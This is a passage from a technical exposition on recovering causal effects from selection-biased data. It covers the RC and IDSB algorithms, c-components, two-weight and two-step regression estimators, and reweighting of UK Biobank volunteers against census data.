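Without hidden common causes, the population distribution is the product of the distributions P(v_i | pa_i) of each variable given its parents. Setting X to x removes the factor for X and leaves the others unchanged. To compute P(y | do(x)), the analyst multiplies the remaining factors and sums over every variable except X and Y. The factors for variables that do not lead to Y after X is deleted from the graph sum to 1, so she needs only the factors for the set D, which contains Y and every variable that still leads to it.

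The factor P(v_i | pa_i) of a variable V_i is recoverable from selected data if and only if V_i is not an ancestor of S. A variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, so if S is not a descendant of V_i, P(v_i | pa_i) = P(v_i | pa_i, S=1). If S is a descendant, conditioning on the parents cannot block the directed path from V_i to S, and Theorem 1 from 2014 rules out recovery.

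Bareinboim and Tian proved that P(y | do(x)) is recoverable from selected data alone if and only if no variable in D is an ancestor of S. The formula is then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ Π P(v_i | pa_i, S=1),

where the product runs over the variables in D and the sum over the values of all of them except Y. The "only if" half needs its own proof, because an effect could in principle be recoverable even though one of its factors is not. Bareinboim and Tian again constructed pairs of populations with the same selected data and different effects. In one population the arrows into S have their usual influence, and in the other the sample is random.

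The training programme can illustrate the theorem. In a graph like their first example, schooling (Z) affects earnings and whether a person has heard of the programme (W1). Living near the job centre (W2) affects whether she has heard of it, whether she enrols and whether the survey reaches her. Having heard of the programme also affects whether she enrols.

Adjusting for the direct causes of the treatment, here W1 and W2, always removes confounding if they are all measured. The formula requires P(y | x, w1, w2), which is recoverable, and P(w1, w2), which is not, because the sample contains too many people who live nearby. Schooling removes the confounding equally well, and both P(y | x, z) and P(z) are recoverable. The theorem leads straight to schooling. After the analyst deletes enrolment, only schooling still leads to earnings, and neither of them affects who responds, so

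P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z, S=1) P(z | S=1).

Bareinboim and Tian conclude that the effect is recoverable only with {Z}, but this is true only if the analyst checks each term of the formula separately. By the 2017 criterion, adjusting for W1 and W2 with sample weights also gives the correct effect in this graph. The term-by-term check rejects this adjustment because P(w1, w2 | S=1) differs from the population distribution of W1 and W2, even though the weights are correct.

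Their other two graphs show how a single variable can prevent recovery. Suppose that living nearby affects enrolment, that both affect who responds, and that only enrolment affects earnings. Then D contains only earnings, and the effect is P(y | x, S=1). If schooling also affects both enrolment and earnings, it is in D, and it is an ancestor of S because enrolment affects who responds. The effect is then no longer recoverable. The previous section's example with motivation has the same problem, and the theorem shows that no other formula could have solved it using the sample alone.

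The theorem also covers variables between treatment and outcome. If the programme works partly by getting people into full-time jobs, and job status affects who responds, then job status is in D and is an ancestor of S. The analyst cannot recover the effect from the selected data alone and needs external data on job status.

### Where separate checks go wrong

With hidden common causes, the effect can be recoverable even if none of the factors in the usual formula is. Bareinboim and Tian show this with the graph

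S ← W1 → W2 → X → Y, with W2 ↔ Y.

The previous section's example about contacts has this form. People who live near the job centre (W1) are more likely to respond and to have heard of the programme (W2). Having heard of it affects enrolment. Good contacts, which are unmeasured, affect both earnings and whether someone has heard of the programme.

W2 is the only direct cause of enrolment, so the usual adjustment formula is Σ P(y | x, w2) P(w2). In the population, 75 per cent have heard of the programme, and 60 per cent of those have high earnings. In the sample, these figures are 90 and 53 per cent. By Theorem 1, neither factor in the formula is recoverable. Adding W1 to the adjustment set makes the first factor, P(y | x, w1, w2), recoverable, but not the second, P(w1, w2).

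The solution is to deal with selection before confounding. If a lottery decided enrolment, earnings would be independent of responding, so by the first rule of the do-calculus, P(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), S=1). The analyst can then adjust for W2 with sample weights, as in the previous section:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_{w2} P(y | x, w2, S=1) P(w2 | S=1).

The errors in the two factors cancel. Bareinboim and Tian note that Angrist's 1997 treatment of selection missed this possibility.

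Hünermund and Bareinboim work through a graph that fits the same story with one more arrow. Suppose that living nearby also affects enrolment directly, because the journey is short. Adjusting for W2 alone would now open the path X ← W1 → W2 ↔ Y. The do-calculus gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_{w2} P(y | x, w1, w2, S=1) P(w2 | w1, S=1).

This formula has no sum over w1, so the analyst can choose any one value of w1. For example, she could use only respondents who live near the job centre. They are a random sample of all people who live there, since only where people live affects who responds. Where people live is also unrelated to what they would earn if a lottery decided enrolment.

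Bareinboim and Tian use the graph X → S with X ↔ Y to show that an effect can be unrecoverable from a selected sample even if it is identifiable from a random sample and S and Y are independent after the intervention. Suppose that the programme has no effect on earnings, that unmeasured motivation affects both enrolment and earnings, and that enrolled people are more likely to respond. Then P(y | do(x)) is just P(y), the share of high earners in the population, which could be estimated from a random sample. If a lottery decided enrolment, earnings would be independent of responding, so both conditions hold.

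But the selected data do not give P(y). With the figures from the first section's example, 40 per cent of the population has high earnings. If everyone who enrolled responds, but only a quarter of the rest do, 47 per cent of respondents have high earnings.

The first rule of the do-calculus allows the analyst to replace P(y | do(x)) with P(y | do(x), S=1), but the derivation fails at the next step. She cannot delete do(x), even though the programme has no effect on earnings, because enrolment affects who responds and the intervention therefore changes whom S=1 selects. If everyone enrolled, the respondents would represent the population, while the actual respondents include too many motivated people. With external data on the enrolment rate, she could solve the problem by averaging the shares of high earners among enrolled and unenrolled respondents, weighted by that rate.

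### Groups of variables linked by hidden causes

RC handles confounding and selection together by factoring the distribution in a way that remains valid when there are hidden common causes. Two variables belong to the same c-component if a path of only two-headed arrows connects them. A variable that shares no hidden cause with any other is its own c-component. In the contacts graph, the c-components are {W1}, {X}, {W2, Y} and {S}.

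The c-factor Q[C] of a set C is the distribution that the variables in C would have if an experimenter set all the other variables:

Q[C] = P(c | do(all other variables)) = Σ_u P(u) Π P(v_i | pa_i, u_i).

Here u stands for the hidden causes, u_i for those that affect V_i, and the product runs over the variables in C. If a variable has no hidden common causes, its c-factor is P(v_i | pa_i), so the factors for fully observed graphs are a special case.

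The population's distribution is the product of the c-factors of its c-components. With a random sample, an analyst can compute each of them by putting the variables in causal order and multiplying the probabilities of the members of the c-component, each given all earlier variables. For example,

Q[W2, Y] = P(w2 | w1) P(y | w1, w2, x).

The causal effect P(y | do(x)) is also a product of c-factors, one for each c-component of D, summed over every variable in D except Y. In the graph about contacts, D contains only Y, so the target is Q[Y]. The larger c-factor Q[W2, Y] can be computed from the data. W2 affects Y only through X, which the experimenter sets, so summing Q[W2, Y] over W2 gives Q[Y].

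This is not always possible. If X affects Y and shares a hidden cause with it, the analyst can get Q[X, Y] from the data but cannot sum out X, because X leads to Y within the c-component. IDENTIFY, a subroutine Tian published in 2002, alternates between summing out the variables that do not lead to the target and splitting what remains into smaller c-components. If it can do neither before reaching the target, even a random sample would not identify the target.

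In selected data, an unknown fraction multiplies the c-factors:

P(v | S=1) = P(S=1 | pa_S) / P(S=1) · Π Q[C_i].

The fraction depends only on the direct causes of S. If a c-component contains no ancestor of S, the analyst can put all ancestors of S before it in the causal order and compute the c-factor from probabilities conditional on those ancestors. The unknown fraction appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each probability, so it cancels, and the c-factor is recoverable.

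### The algorithm RC

To recover the c-factor Q[E] of one of the c-components of D, RC proceeds as follows:

1. Sum out every variable that leads neither to E nor to S.
2. Find the c-components that contain no ancestor of S. Their c-factors are recoverable.
3. If there are none, report failure.
4. If E lies within one of them, compute Q[E] from its c-factor with IDENTIFY.
5. Otherwise, divide the distribution by the recovered c-factors, delete their variables from the graph and start again.

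RC's power comes from its last step. After a deletion, other variables may no longer be ancestors of E or S, and summing them out can split a c-component that contained both E and an ancestor of S.

Correa and colleagues demonstrate this on a graph with W1 → X → Y, W2 → S and W2 ↔ W1 ↔ Y. For example, X and Y could again be enrolment and earnings, and W1 whether a person has heard of the programme. W2 could be whether she uses the town library, where the researchers hand out most of their questionnaires. People who live in the town centre are more likely to have heard of the programme and to use the library, and a person's contacts affect both her earnings and whether she has heard of the programme. Nobody measured contacts or where people live.

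The target is Q[Y]. Every variable leads to Y or S, so RC cannot sum anything out at first. The c-components are {X}, {W1, W2, Y} and {S}. Library use affects S, so the c-component that contains earnings is not recoverable as a whole. Enrolment is not an ancestor of S, so its c-factor is recoverable:

Q[X] = P(x | w1, w2, S=1).

Dividing the selected distribution by it leaves

P(y | x, w1, w2, S=1) P(w1, w2 | S=1).

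With X gone, W1 no longer leads to Y or S, so RC sums over it. But W1 was also the only link between W2 and Y. In the remaining graph, Y is a c-component by itself and does not affect S. RC therefore recovers its c-factor by dividing by the sum over y, which is P(w2 | S=1). The result is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_{w1} P(y | x, w1, w2, S=1) P(w1 | w2, S=1).

Suppose half of the population has good contacts and, independently, half lives in the town centre. Anyone with good contacts or a home in the centre has heard of the programme. Half of those who have heard of it enrol, as do a tenth of the others. Without the programme, 80 per cent of people with good contacts and 20 per cent of the others have high earnings, and the programme raises both figures by 10 percentage points. The true rates of high earnings are therefore 60 per cent with the programme and 50 per cent without it. Eighty per cent of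 people in the centre and 20 per cent of the others use the library. The survey reaches 80 per cent of library users and 20 per cent of everyone else.

Among respondents, 64 per cent of enrolled people and 47 per cent of the others have high earnings, so the programme seems to raise that share by 17 or 18 points instead of 10. The formula corrects this error in each group of respondents.

| Respondents | Have heard | High earnings if enrolled and have heard | High earnings if enrolled and have not heard | Result of the formula |
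|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library users | 90% | 63.3% | 30% | 60% |
| Others | 60% | 80% | 30% | 60% |

The effect does not depend on w2, so the formula must give the same result for both groups. If the results differ by more than sampling error, the graph is wrong. Adjusting for W1 with sample weights would also work in this graph, but RC does not need a list of candidate adjustment sets, and its running time grows polynomially with the size of the graph.

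### Why a failure of RC is final

Bareinboim and Tian proved in 2015 that RC is sound. Correa and colleagues proved that it is complete, with details in a technical report by Correa, Tian and Bareinboim (2018), *Identification of Causal Effect in the Presence of Selection Bias*. The completeness proof relies on the proper backdoor graph, which leaves out the first arrow of every causal path from X to Y.

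Their first theorem is that the effect is not recoverable from selected data if Y and S are not d-separated in this graph. In the proof, they choose one open path between Y and S, which can be an arrow from Y to S, a longer chain, or a path through a common cause, observed or hidden. They delete every arrow that is not on this path and construct two populations for the remaining graph, much as in the proof of Theorem 1 of 2014. This is enough because restoring the deleted arrows cannot make the effect recoverable.

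They then show that RC reports failure in only two situations. In the first, IDENTIFY gets stuck, and even a random sample would not identify the effect. In the second, no c-component is recoverable in step 3, which means that every c-component in the remaining graph contains an ancestor of S. The proper backdoor graph then always has an open path between S and Y, which runs from S back up the arrows into it, across two-headed arrows if necessary, and down to Y. The first theorem therefore rules out recovery.

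It follows that an effect is recoverable from selected data alone if and only if it is identifiable from a random sample and Y and S are d-separated in the proper backdoor graph. The simple recipe given earlier was almost right, but it tested independence in the wrong graph. For example, in the graph X → S with X ↔ Y, deleting the arrows into X separates Y from S. The proper backdoor graph keeps these arrows, so the path Y ↔ X → S stays open. In the examples about contacts and the library, having heard of the programme is a collider and blocks the path. When there are no external data, the 2018 criterion for adjustment pairs includes the same condition.

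The proof that RC is complete covers P(y | do(x)) for the whole population. *Causal Effect Identification from Multiple Incomplete Data Sources* (Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen, 2019) lists RC's completeness as unknown for conditional effects P(y | do(x), z), such as the effect of a programme among people over 40. According to the same paper, analysts can run RC with the R package causaleffect.

### Recovering a sum without its parts

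If RC fails, the analyst needs external data, and she can often start by extending them to variables they don't cover. Suppose that the census covers the variables T₀, and that some other variables T′ are independent of S given T₀. Then the sample's P(t′ | t₀, S=1) equals the population's P(t′ | t₀), and multiplying it by P(t₀) from the census gives the population's joint distribution of T₀ and T′. In the previous section's hospital example, we used this method to calculate the share of people with a genetic condition from population data on headaches.

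External data also change which factors she needs. With selected data alone, the effect is recoverable only if every one of its c-factors is. With external data this is no longer true, as Correa and colleagues show with an example that could run as follows. A person's schooling (Z) affects enrolment and earnings, and her parents' schooling (R) affects her own. Her parents' schooling also affects whether she responds to the survey, and unmeasured conscientiousness affects both her schooling and whether she responds. The census records only her own schooling. The effect of enrolment on earnings is

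P(y | do(x)) = Σ_{z,r} P(y | x, z) P(z | r) P(r).

The sample gives P(y | x, z) correctly, but neither P(r) nor P(z | r) is recoverable. Suppose the census shows that half of the population has a lot of schooling. Perhaps half of all parents have a lot of schooling, as do 70 per cent of their children and 30 per cent of other children. Or perhaps only a quarter of parents do, and the figures for the two groups of children are 80 and 40 per cent. Both possibilities are consistent with the census and, with suitable response rates, with the sample.

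The analyst does not have to decide between them. Earnings depend on the parents' schooling only through the person's own schooling, so she can first sum P(z | r) P(r) over r. This gives P(z), which is in the census. The effect is therefore Σ_z P(y | x, z, S=1) P(z).

### The algorithm IDSB

IDSB applies this idea to any graph. It discards variables that lead to neither Y nor S, and uses the sample to extend the external data where it can. It then treats the variables in D that are still missing from the external data, apart from Y, as hidden. This merges some c-factors into sums, and the analyst needs only these sums. IDSB first tries to compute each sum from the external data with IDENTIFY. If that fails, it tries to recover the c-factors inside the sum one at a time.

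Correa and colleagues extended RC to an algorithm called RCE, which also uses external data. With selected data alone, a c-component is unrecoverable if it contains an ancestor of S. RCE can take the probabilities of such ancestors from the external data and those of the remaining variables from the sample. This fails for a c-component if one of its variables is an ancestor of S, or of a variable in the same c-component as S, and is either missing from the external data or a direct effect of a missing variable. If RCE cannot recover any c-component directly, it also tries to recover a c-component other than the target in a smaller graph, so that it can divide by the result.

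Their largest example has six covariates, three of them in the external data. IDSB takes the distribution of one covariate from the external data and then needs only Q[Y]. To find Q[Y], RCE computes the c-factor of another covariate from the external data and divides by it. It then sums out a variable that has become irrelevant, divides by the c-factor of X, sums out two more variables, and obtains Q[Y] from what remains.

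IDSB is strictly more powerful than the 2018 criterion for adjustment pairs. Correa and colleagues proved that it succeeds whenever an adjustment pair exists, and they gave an example that it solves although no adjustment formula is valid:

W1 → W2 → X → Y, with W2 → S, W1 ↔ X and W1 ↔ Y.

Suppose the job centre uses a short test (W1) to decide whom to invite to the programme (W2). Unmeasured eagerness affects both the test score and enrolment, and unmeasured skill affects both the score and earnings. The survey goes mainly to people who were invited, and the job centre publishes how many invitations it sent.

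Adjustment fails here even with a random sample. The path X ← W2 ← W1 ↔ Y is open unless the analyst conditions on the score (W1) or the invitation (W2). But the score is a collider on X ↔ W1 ↔ Y and the invitation is its effect, so conditioning on either opens this second path.

IDSB finds a formula that is not an average over strata but a ratio of two averages. One can understand it by imagining that a lottery decides who receives an invitation. Because only the score affects invitations, adjusting for the score shows how many people would then enrol, and how many would enrol and have high earnings. In that lottery, the score no longer affects enrolment and nothing confounds enrolment and earnings. The share of high earners among those who enrol is therefore the causal quantity:

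P(y | do(x)) = Σ_{w1} P(x, y | w1, w2, S=1) P(w1) / Σ_{w1} P(x | w1, w2, S=1) P(w1).

The formula holds for either value of w2. The share P(w1) of each score in the population is the average of its shares among invited and uninvited respondents, weighted by the true number of invitations.

Suppose that half of the population is eager and, independently, half is skilled, and that anyone who is eager, skilled or both gets a high score. The centre invites 80 per cent of high scorers and 20 per cent of low scorers. Of the people invited, 80 per cent of those who are eager and 40 per cent of the others enrol. With the programme, 90 per cent of skilled people and 50 per cent of the others have high earnings, compared with 70 and 30 per cent without it. Across the whole population, therefore, 70 per cent would have high earnings with the programme and 50 per cent without it.

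Among the invited respondents with a high score, 66.7 per cent enrolled, and 49.3 per cent enrolled and have high earnings. For invited respondents with a low score, the figures are 40 and 20 per cent. If the survey reaches 80 per cent of invited people and 20 per cent of the rest, 86 per cent of respondents have a high score. The published number of invitations shows that the correct share is 75 per cent. The formula gives

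(0.75 × 0.493 + 0.25 × 0.2) / (0.75 × 0.667 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

For people without the programme, it gives 0.50. Adjusting for the score among invited people would instead give 0.68 and 0.54, underestimating the effect by 6 points even with the correct shares. A high scorer who is not eager must be skilled, so among high scorers, those who did not enrol are more skilled on average than those who did.

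### Is IDSB complete?

Correa and colleagues proved IDSB sound, but wrote that it was "not clear at this point" whether it misses recoverable effects. The question still seems to be open, though two later works come close to answering it. Correa's 2021 doctoral thesis, *A Computational Perspective of Causal Inference and the Data Fusion Problem*, combines selection bias with other problems, such as using data from different populations and experiments, in a single framework. The method breaks the target and the data sets into factors and tries to match them, but the thesis's abstract doesn't mention a completeness result. Chen and Mooij's 2026 algorithm is complete, but it uses only selected data and targets only the effect among the selected.

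Tikka and colleagues' program, do-search, instead applies the rules of the do-calculus and of probability to the available distributions until it reaches the target or runs out of new expressions. It accepts any number of data sets, which may have different selection variables, for example when people drop out of a long study at different stages. RC and IDSB cannot handle such data. On large graphs, do-search can be slower than specialised algorithms. It is known to be complete only for problems that the do-calculus is known to solve completely, and Tikka and colleagues list its completeness for arbitrary combinations of data sets as unknown.

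Even if IDSB turned out to be complete, its failure would be less conclusive than a failure of RC. In the case-control graph X → Y → S with external data on P(x), IDSB fails, which is correct by the formal definition. But whenever exposure and disease are associated, the analyst can still compute the risk from P(x) as before, by solving an equation for the share of cases instead of multiplying and dividing factors.

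## From formula to estimate: weighting and regression, 2018 to 2026

The adjustment criteria, RC and IDSB all produce formulas made of exact probabilities, such as P(y | x, z, S=1). With a finite sample, an analyst has to estimate these probabilities, and many strata will contain too few people to do so reliably. With ten yes/no covariates and a yes/no treatment, a survey of 5,000 people has an average of between two and three people per combination. If a covariate is continuous, such as income, hardly any two people share a stratum. Analysts address this either by weighting people or by fitting regressions, which use information from similar people.

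### Two weights for each unit

In their 2018 paper on adjustment pairs, Correa and colleagues also rewrote their adjustment formula as a weighted average. Each unit i in the selected data gets two weights:

w_i = 1 / P(x_i | z_i, S=1)

w_i^S = P(z_i^T) / P(z_i^T | S=1) = P(S=1) / P(S=1 | z_i^T).

The weight w_i corrects for confounding by counting people more if their treatment is unusual for people with their covariates. The weight w_i^S corrects for selection by counting people more if the sample contains too few people like them. The estimated average of Y under do(x) is

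(1/n) Σ w_i · w_i^S · Y_i,

where the sum runs over the units with X_i = x, and n is the number of all selected units. The analyst can estimate w_i from the selected data, usually with a logistic regression of treatment on the covariates. For w_i^S she has to compare the selected data with the external data. The estimator is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the sample grows, if both models are correct. When no external data are necessary, w_i^S drops out.

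In the earlier example, 80 per cent of young people and 20 per cent of old people answer a survey, and each group is half of the population. Suppose 1,000 people respond, and 300 of them enrolled in the training programme.

| Enrolled respondents | Number | With high earnings | w | w^S | w · w^S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 200 of 800 | 80 | 4 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Old | 100 of 200 | 80 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |

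The estimate is (80 × 2.5 + 80 × 5)/1,000 = 0.60, which is correct because 40 per cent of young people and 80 per cent of old people have high earnings with the programme.

Now suppose that only 2 per cent of old people respond, so that overlap still holds formally but is thin. Of 1,000 respondents, about 24 are old and 12 of these enrolled, and each of the 12 has a weight of 41. If one of them has low instead of high earnings, the estimate falls by 4 percentage points.

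One can express the loss of precision as an effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would give equally precise estimates. A common approximation is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With the selection weights alone, the 1,000 respondents have an effective sample size of 640 when 20 per cent of old people respond, and 95 when 2 per cent do.

Analysts often clip very small selection probabilities, raising them to some minimum. This makes the estimate more stable but brings back part of the bias. If the analyst clips old people's selection probability from 2 per cent to 5 per cent and rescales the weights, they count as 29 per cent of the population instead of 50, and the estimated effect of the programme falls from 0.25 to 0.19.

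### Repeated regression

*Correcting for Selection Bias and Missing Response in Regression using Privileged Information* (Boeken, de Kroon and colleagues, 2023) starts from the 2014 theorems and notes that a formula for P(y | x) does not show how to fit a regression, especially with continuous variables. In one example, a bank wants to predict from an application (X) whether the borrower will default (Y). It decides whom to lend to partly based on costly expert advice (Z), and it observes defaults only on the loans it issued. The bank cannot simply add the advice to its model, because it wants predictions without paying the expert each time.

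If Y is independent of S given X and Z, the bank can use repeated regression:

1. In the selected data, regress Y on X and Z.
2. Use this regression to predict Y for every unit in the external data, which contain X and Z but not Y.
3. Regress the predictions on X.

This method applies Theorem 2 of the 2014 paper with regressions instead of probability tables. It therefore estimates the average of Y given X, which is the causal effect only if there is no confounding.

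External data on Z can be much cheaper to collect than data on Y. Boeken and colleagues mention a Venezuelan hospital's data on women who had a biopsy or a similar examination for cervical cancer, and who may have come because of symptoms. A questionnaire about symptoms, given to a random sample of women, would supply the external data without further biopsies.

The paper compares repeated regression with two alternatives. Weighted regression fits Y on X in the selected data, with weights P(S=1)/P(S=1 | x, z). The doubly robust version starts from repeated regression, fits a weighted regression to its errors on the observed outcomes, and adds the result as a correction. It is consistent if either part is. The weights contain only a ratio of selection probabilities, which the analyst can estimate from the two data sets as Correa and colleagues do, although Boeken and colleagues write that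 under selection bias she must assume the probabilities.

To test the methods, they listed all 550 causal graphs over X, Y, Z and S that fit their assumptions, including graphs with hidden common causes. For each graph they generated 50 data sets of 2,000 units, with randomly drawn non-linear relationships. The table shows the average squared prediction error. The last two columns cover only the graphs in which X affects selection, one for values of X that occur in the selected data and the other for values beyond them.

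| Method | All graphs | Inside the observed range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.11 | – | – |
| Repeated regression | 2.01 | 1.46 | 2.89 |
| Weighted regression | 4.18 | 1.27 | 10.81 |
| Doubly robust | 4.51 | 1.24 | 12.34 |
| Regression on complete data | 0.98 | – | – |

Weighting did worse than no correction overall, but slightly better than repeated regression inside the observed range. It fails when extrapolating because reweighting cannot replace units that never enter the data, and the large weights near the edge of the range can bend the fitted curve in the wrong direction. Repeated regression does better outside the range because the external data contain Z for the missing units, and Z helps to predict Y. But it assumes that the relationship between Y, X and Z stays the same where nobody has observed Y, which neither the graph nor the data can guarantee.

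The choice of method is also hard to check. In another of the paper's simulations, the error in the whole population was 24.1 for the uncorrected regression and 8.8 for repeated regression. On test data with the same selection as the training data, the uncorrected regression seemed better, with an error of 7.6 against 8.1. A bank that tested both models on its own issued loans would therefore pick the wrong one. Weighting the test errors does not reliably solve this either. Across the 550 graphs, repeated regression ranked last by weighted test error, although its true error was the lowest. Boeken and colleagues recommend testing on an unbiased random sample wherever possible.

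They also warn that the confidence intervals a statistics program prints after step 3 are generally invalid, because the program treats the predictions as if they were observed outcomes.

### Adding confounding

*Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (Hafer and Marx, 2025) extended this approach to causal effects. In its example, a bank wants to know how income (X) affects loan default (Y), and unmeasured financial literacy affects both. The bank again sees defaults only for the loans it issued, and its lending decisions depend on income and other factors, such as spending, existing loans and the loan amount.

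They divide the covariates into Z⁺ and Z⁻ as the selection-backdoor criterion does, and they keep its conditions on backdoor paths and on paths between Y and S. In the example, Z⁺ is the person's job, which income does not affect, and Z⁻ is spending and the other loan variables, which income does affect. Z⁺ blocks the backdoor paths because financial literacy affects income only through the job.

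The effect is then

E[Y | do(x)] = Σ_{z⁺} E[ E[Y | x, z⁺, Z⁻, S=1] | x, z⁺ ] P(z⁺).

The inner average comes from the selected data. The analyst then averages over Z⁻ among people with the same x and z⁺, and finally over Z⁺ in the whole population. Because they do not hold Z⁻ fixed when the treatment changes, Hafer and Marx can drop the criterion's condition that excludes most consequences of the treatment. But the external data must include the treatment as well as the covariates.

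No adjustment formula works in the loan example. The analyst needs to adjust for spending to separate default from selection, but spending is a collider between income and financial literacy, so adjusting for it creates a new bias.

If the relationships are linear, the formula turns into two regressions. In the selected data, the analyst fits

Y = β₀ + β₁X + β₂Z⁺ + β₃Z⁻.

In the external data, she fits Z⁻ = γ₀ + γ₁X + γ₂Z⁺ and computes the mean m of Z⁺. The two-step estimate is

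β₀ + β₁x + β₂m + β₃(γ₀ + γ₁x + γ₂m).

She can add squares and other functions of the variables in the same way.

One of the paper's simulations has the same graph as the loan example, and we can work out what the regressions converge to. If U is the unmeasured factor and all noise is normal, the model is

Z⁺ = 2U + noise, X = Z⁺ + noise, Z⁻ = X + 2U + noise, Y = 0.5X² + 2Z⁻ + 2U + noise.

The true effect is 0.5x² + 2x, because X raises Z⁻ one for one. Since Z⁻ also carries information about U, the regression in the selected data gives Z⁻ a coefficient of 2.17 instead of 2 and X a linear coefficient of −0.17 instead of 0. The second step adds the two coefficients, so the errors cancel (−0.17 + 2.17 = 2). Repeated regression converges to 0.5x² + 4x, which is the correct association between X and Y, but its linear term is twice that of the true effect. In 100 runs with 500 external units, the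 two-step estimates were centred on the true curve.

### How the two-step estimator performs

Hafer and Marx simulated six other data-generating processes with confounding, using 100 runs for each sample size. In the first, a single covariate affects both treatment and outcome, and units enter the sample only if the sum of the treatment and the covariate is below −5. With 500 external units, the average squared error over the population was 47.8 without correction, 31.8 with repeated regression and 0.9 with the two-step estimator. With 5,000 units, the two-step error fell to 0.07, while the other two stayed at 30 or more. The regressions included every power of the variables in the true model, which an analyst with real data could not be sure of doing.

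The same simulation shows that the result is fragile when overlap is thin. Hafer and Marx also tried ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero and often stabilises estimates when variables are strongly correlated. It made little difference in most of the six processes, but in this one it raised the error of the two-step estimator from 0.9 to 69.9, which is worse than with no correction. A small bias in the coefficients produced a very large bias in the estimates at treatment values that were rare in the selected data.

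Without confounding, both methods are correct, but the two-step estimator can be more precise. If Z is unrelated to X, the two-step estimator uses only the mean of Z, while repeated regression estimates a slope whose true value is zero, which adds noise. With 500 external units, the error was 0.09 for the two-step estimator and 0.23 for repeated regression. By 5,000 units, the difference had almost disappeared.

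They then added an unmeasured variable U to test violations of the assumptions:

- **U affects only selection.** The assumptions still hold and the estimates remained correct. In one version, units could enter only if U was below 1.5, which excludes about 93 per cent of otherwise eligible units, so the estimator needed a larger sample.
- **U affects only the outcome.** Hafer and Marx report a bias from the missing variable. This is puzzling, because U is independent of everything else in their set-up and should only shift the intercept, which the regression includes.
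- **U affects both.** The covariates no longer separate Y from S, and the estimates are biased. With the same cut-off at 1.5, the selected units have a U that is 1.9 too low on average, and because U enters the outcome with a coefficient of 4, the estimated curve is about 7.8 too low everywhere.

In the last case, the comparison between two treatment levels would still be correct, because U is unrelated to X and Z and the error is the same at every x. If U had also influenced the treatment's effect, the comparison would have been wrong too. Even with these violations, the two-step estimator did better than a regression on the selected data alone.

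Hafer and Marx also used 25 background variables for 985 infants from a randomised trial of home visits. They simulated the treatment, the outcome and the selection, so this does not test whether the assumptions hold in practice.

### Who volunteers for the UK Biobank

The UK Biobank, a health database used in thousands of publications, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its 22 assessment centres between 2006 and 2010, and 5.5 per cent took part. Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) estimated selection weights for these volunteers in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, using the 2011 census as external data.

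They took a random 5 per cent sample of census records, which had a response rate of 95 per cent, and kept only people whose age and location would have qualified them for an invitation. They combined the remaining 687,491 people with 491,268 Biobank volunteers and fitted a probit model to predict whether a record came from the Biobank or the census. The predictors included birth year, sex, ethnicity, education, employment, region, housing, number of cars and self-reported health. With all pairwise interactions there were 4,820 predictors, from which an automatic procedure (LASSO) chose the useful ones. Each volunteer's weight is inversely proportional to their estimated probability of taking part.

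| | Census, people eligible for invitation | Volunteers | Volunteers, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age in 2011 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 56.2 |
| In poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| University degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| Own their home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| Retired | 24.9% | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| White | 88.8% | 94.6% | 89.3% |

Epidemiologists disagree about whether a study needs representative participants to find correct relationships between variables. Van Alten and colleagues compared 21 associations in the census and among the volunteers, and all of them differed. In the census, people born before 1950 were about 5 percentage points more likely to report poor health than younger people. Among the volunteers, they were about half a point less likely, presumably because older people in poor health rarely volunteered. The regression coefficient linking paid work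 and poor health was −0.50 in the census and −0.30 among volunteers.

Weighting removed an average of 87 per cent of the bias in associations between yes/no variables, and 78 per cent in other associations. This is a generous test, because the weights were built from the same variables whose associations were tested. When the researchers left out both variables of an association before estimating the weights, weighting still removed about 69 per cent of the bias. Weighting also raised the sample's average body weight and its proportion of smokers, although the census records neither body weight nor smoking.

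The right answer is unknown for outcomes that no census records. Weighting changed most associations between lifestyle and death only a little, but the one for physical activity changed a lot. People who did no physical activity died at 1.34 times the rate of those who did more than 7.5 hours a week before weighting, and at 2.03 times the rate after it. The weighted ratio is right only if volunteering is unrelated to exercise and health among people who are alike on the census variables. This is doubtful, since a healthy person may be more willing to volunteer than a sick neighbour of the same age and education, even if both describe their health as "good".

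The correction is also expensive. The weighted Biobank is only as informative as a representative sample 32 per cent of its size.

### The same weights in genetic studies

Genome-wide association studies test hundreds of thousands of genetic variants, one at a time, for association with a trait. The effects are tiny, so researchers want huge samples. In *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*, Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2025) applied the census weights to ten traits in 376,900 volunteers of European ancestry.

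For variants that earlier studies without Biobank data had linked to a trait, weighting increased the estimated effects by 18 per cent for alcohol consumption, 11 per cent for years of education, 9 per cent for body mass index and 2 per cent for height, but reduced them by 16 per cent for breast cancer. If people with high or low values of a trait are less likely to volunteer, the trait varies less in the sample and its associations look weaker than they are. Height has little to do with volunteering, so its associations barely changed.

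Standard errors rose by 40 to 87 per cent, depending on the trait. On average the effective sample size fell by 62 per cent, so about 143,000 representative participants would have been as informative as the 376,900 volunteers. The number of variants with a statistically significant link to body mass index fell from 1,205 to 127. Some of the lost associations may have been false positives, but others may have become undetectable because the estimates were noisier.

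An earlier attempt shows that the choice of external data matters. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (2023) used weights from 14 variables in a smaller representative sample and found that weighting mostly changed the size of effects, not their direction. But these weights reduced the effects for education, while the census weights increased them. Van Alten and colleagues trust their census weights more, because the earlier ones relied on a health survey of 22,646 people with a 68 per cent response rate and left out region, one of the strongest predictors of taking part. These are good reasons, but the disagreement means that an analyst with only one set of weights can be misled about the direction of the bias.

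### Patients who never reach the committee

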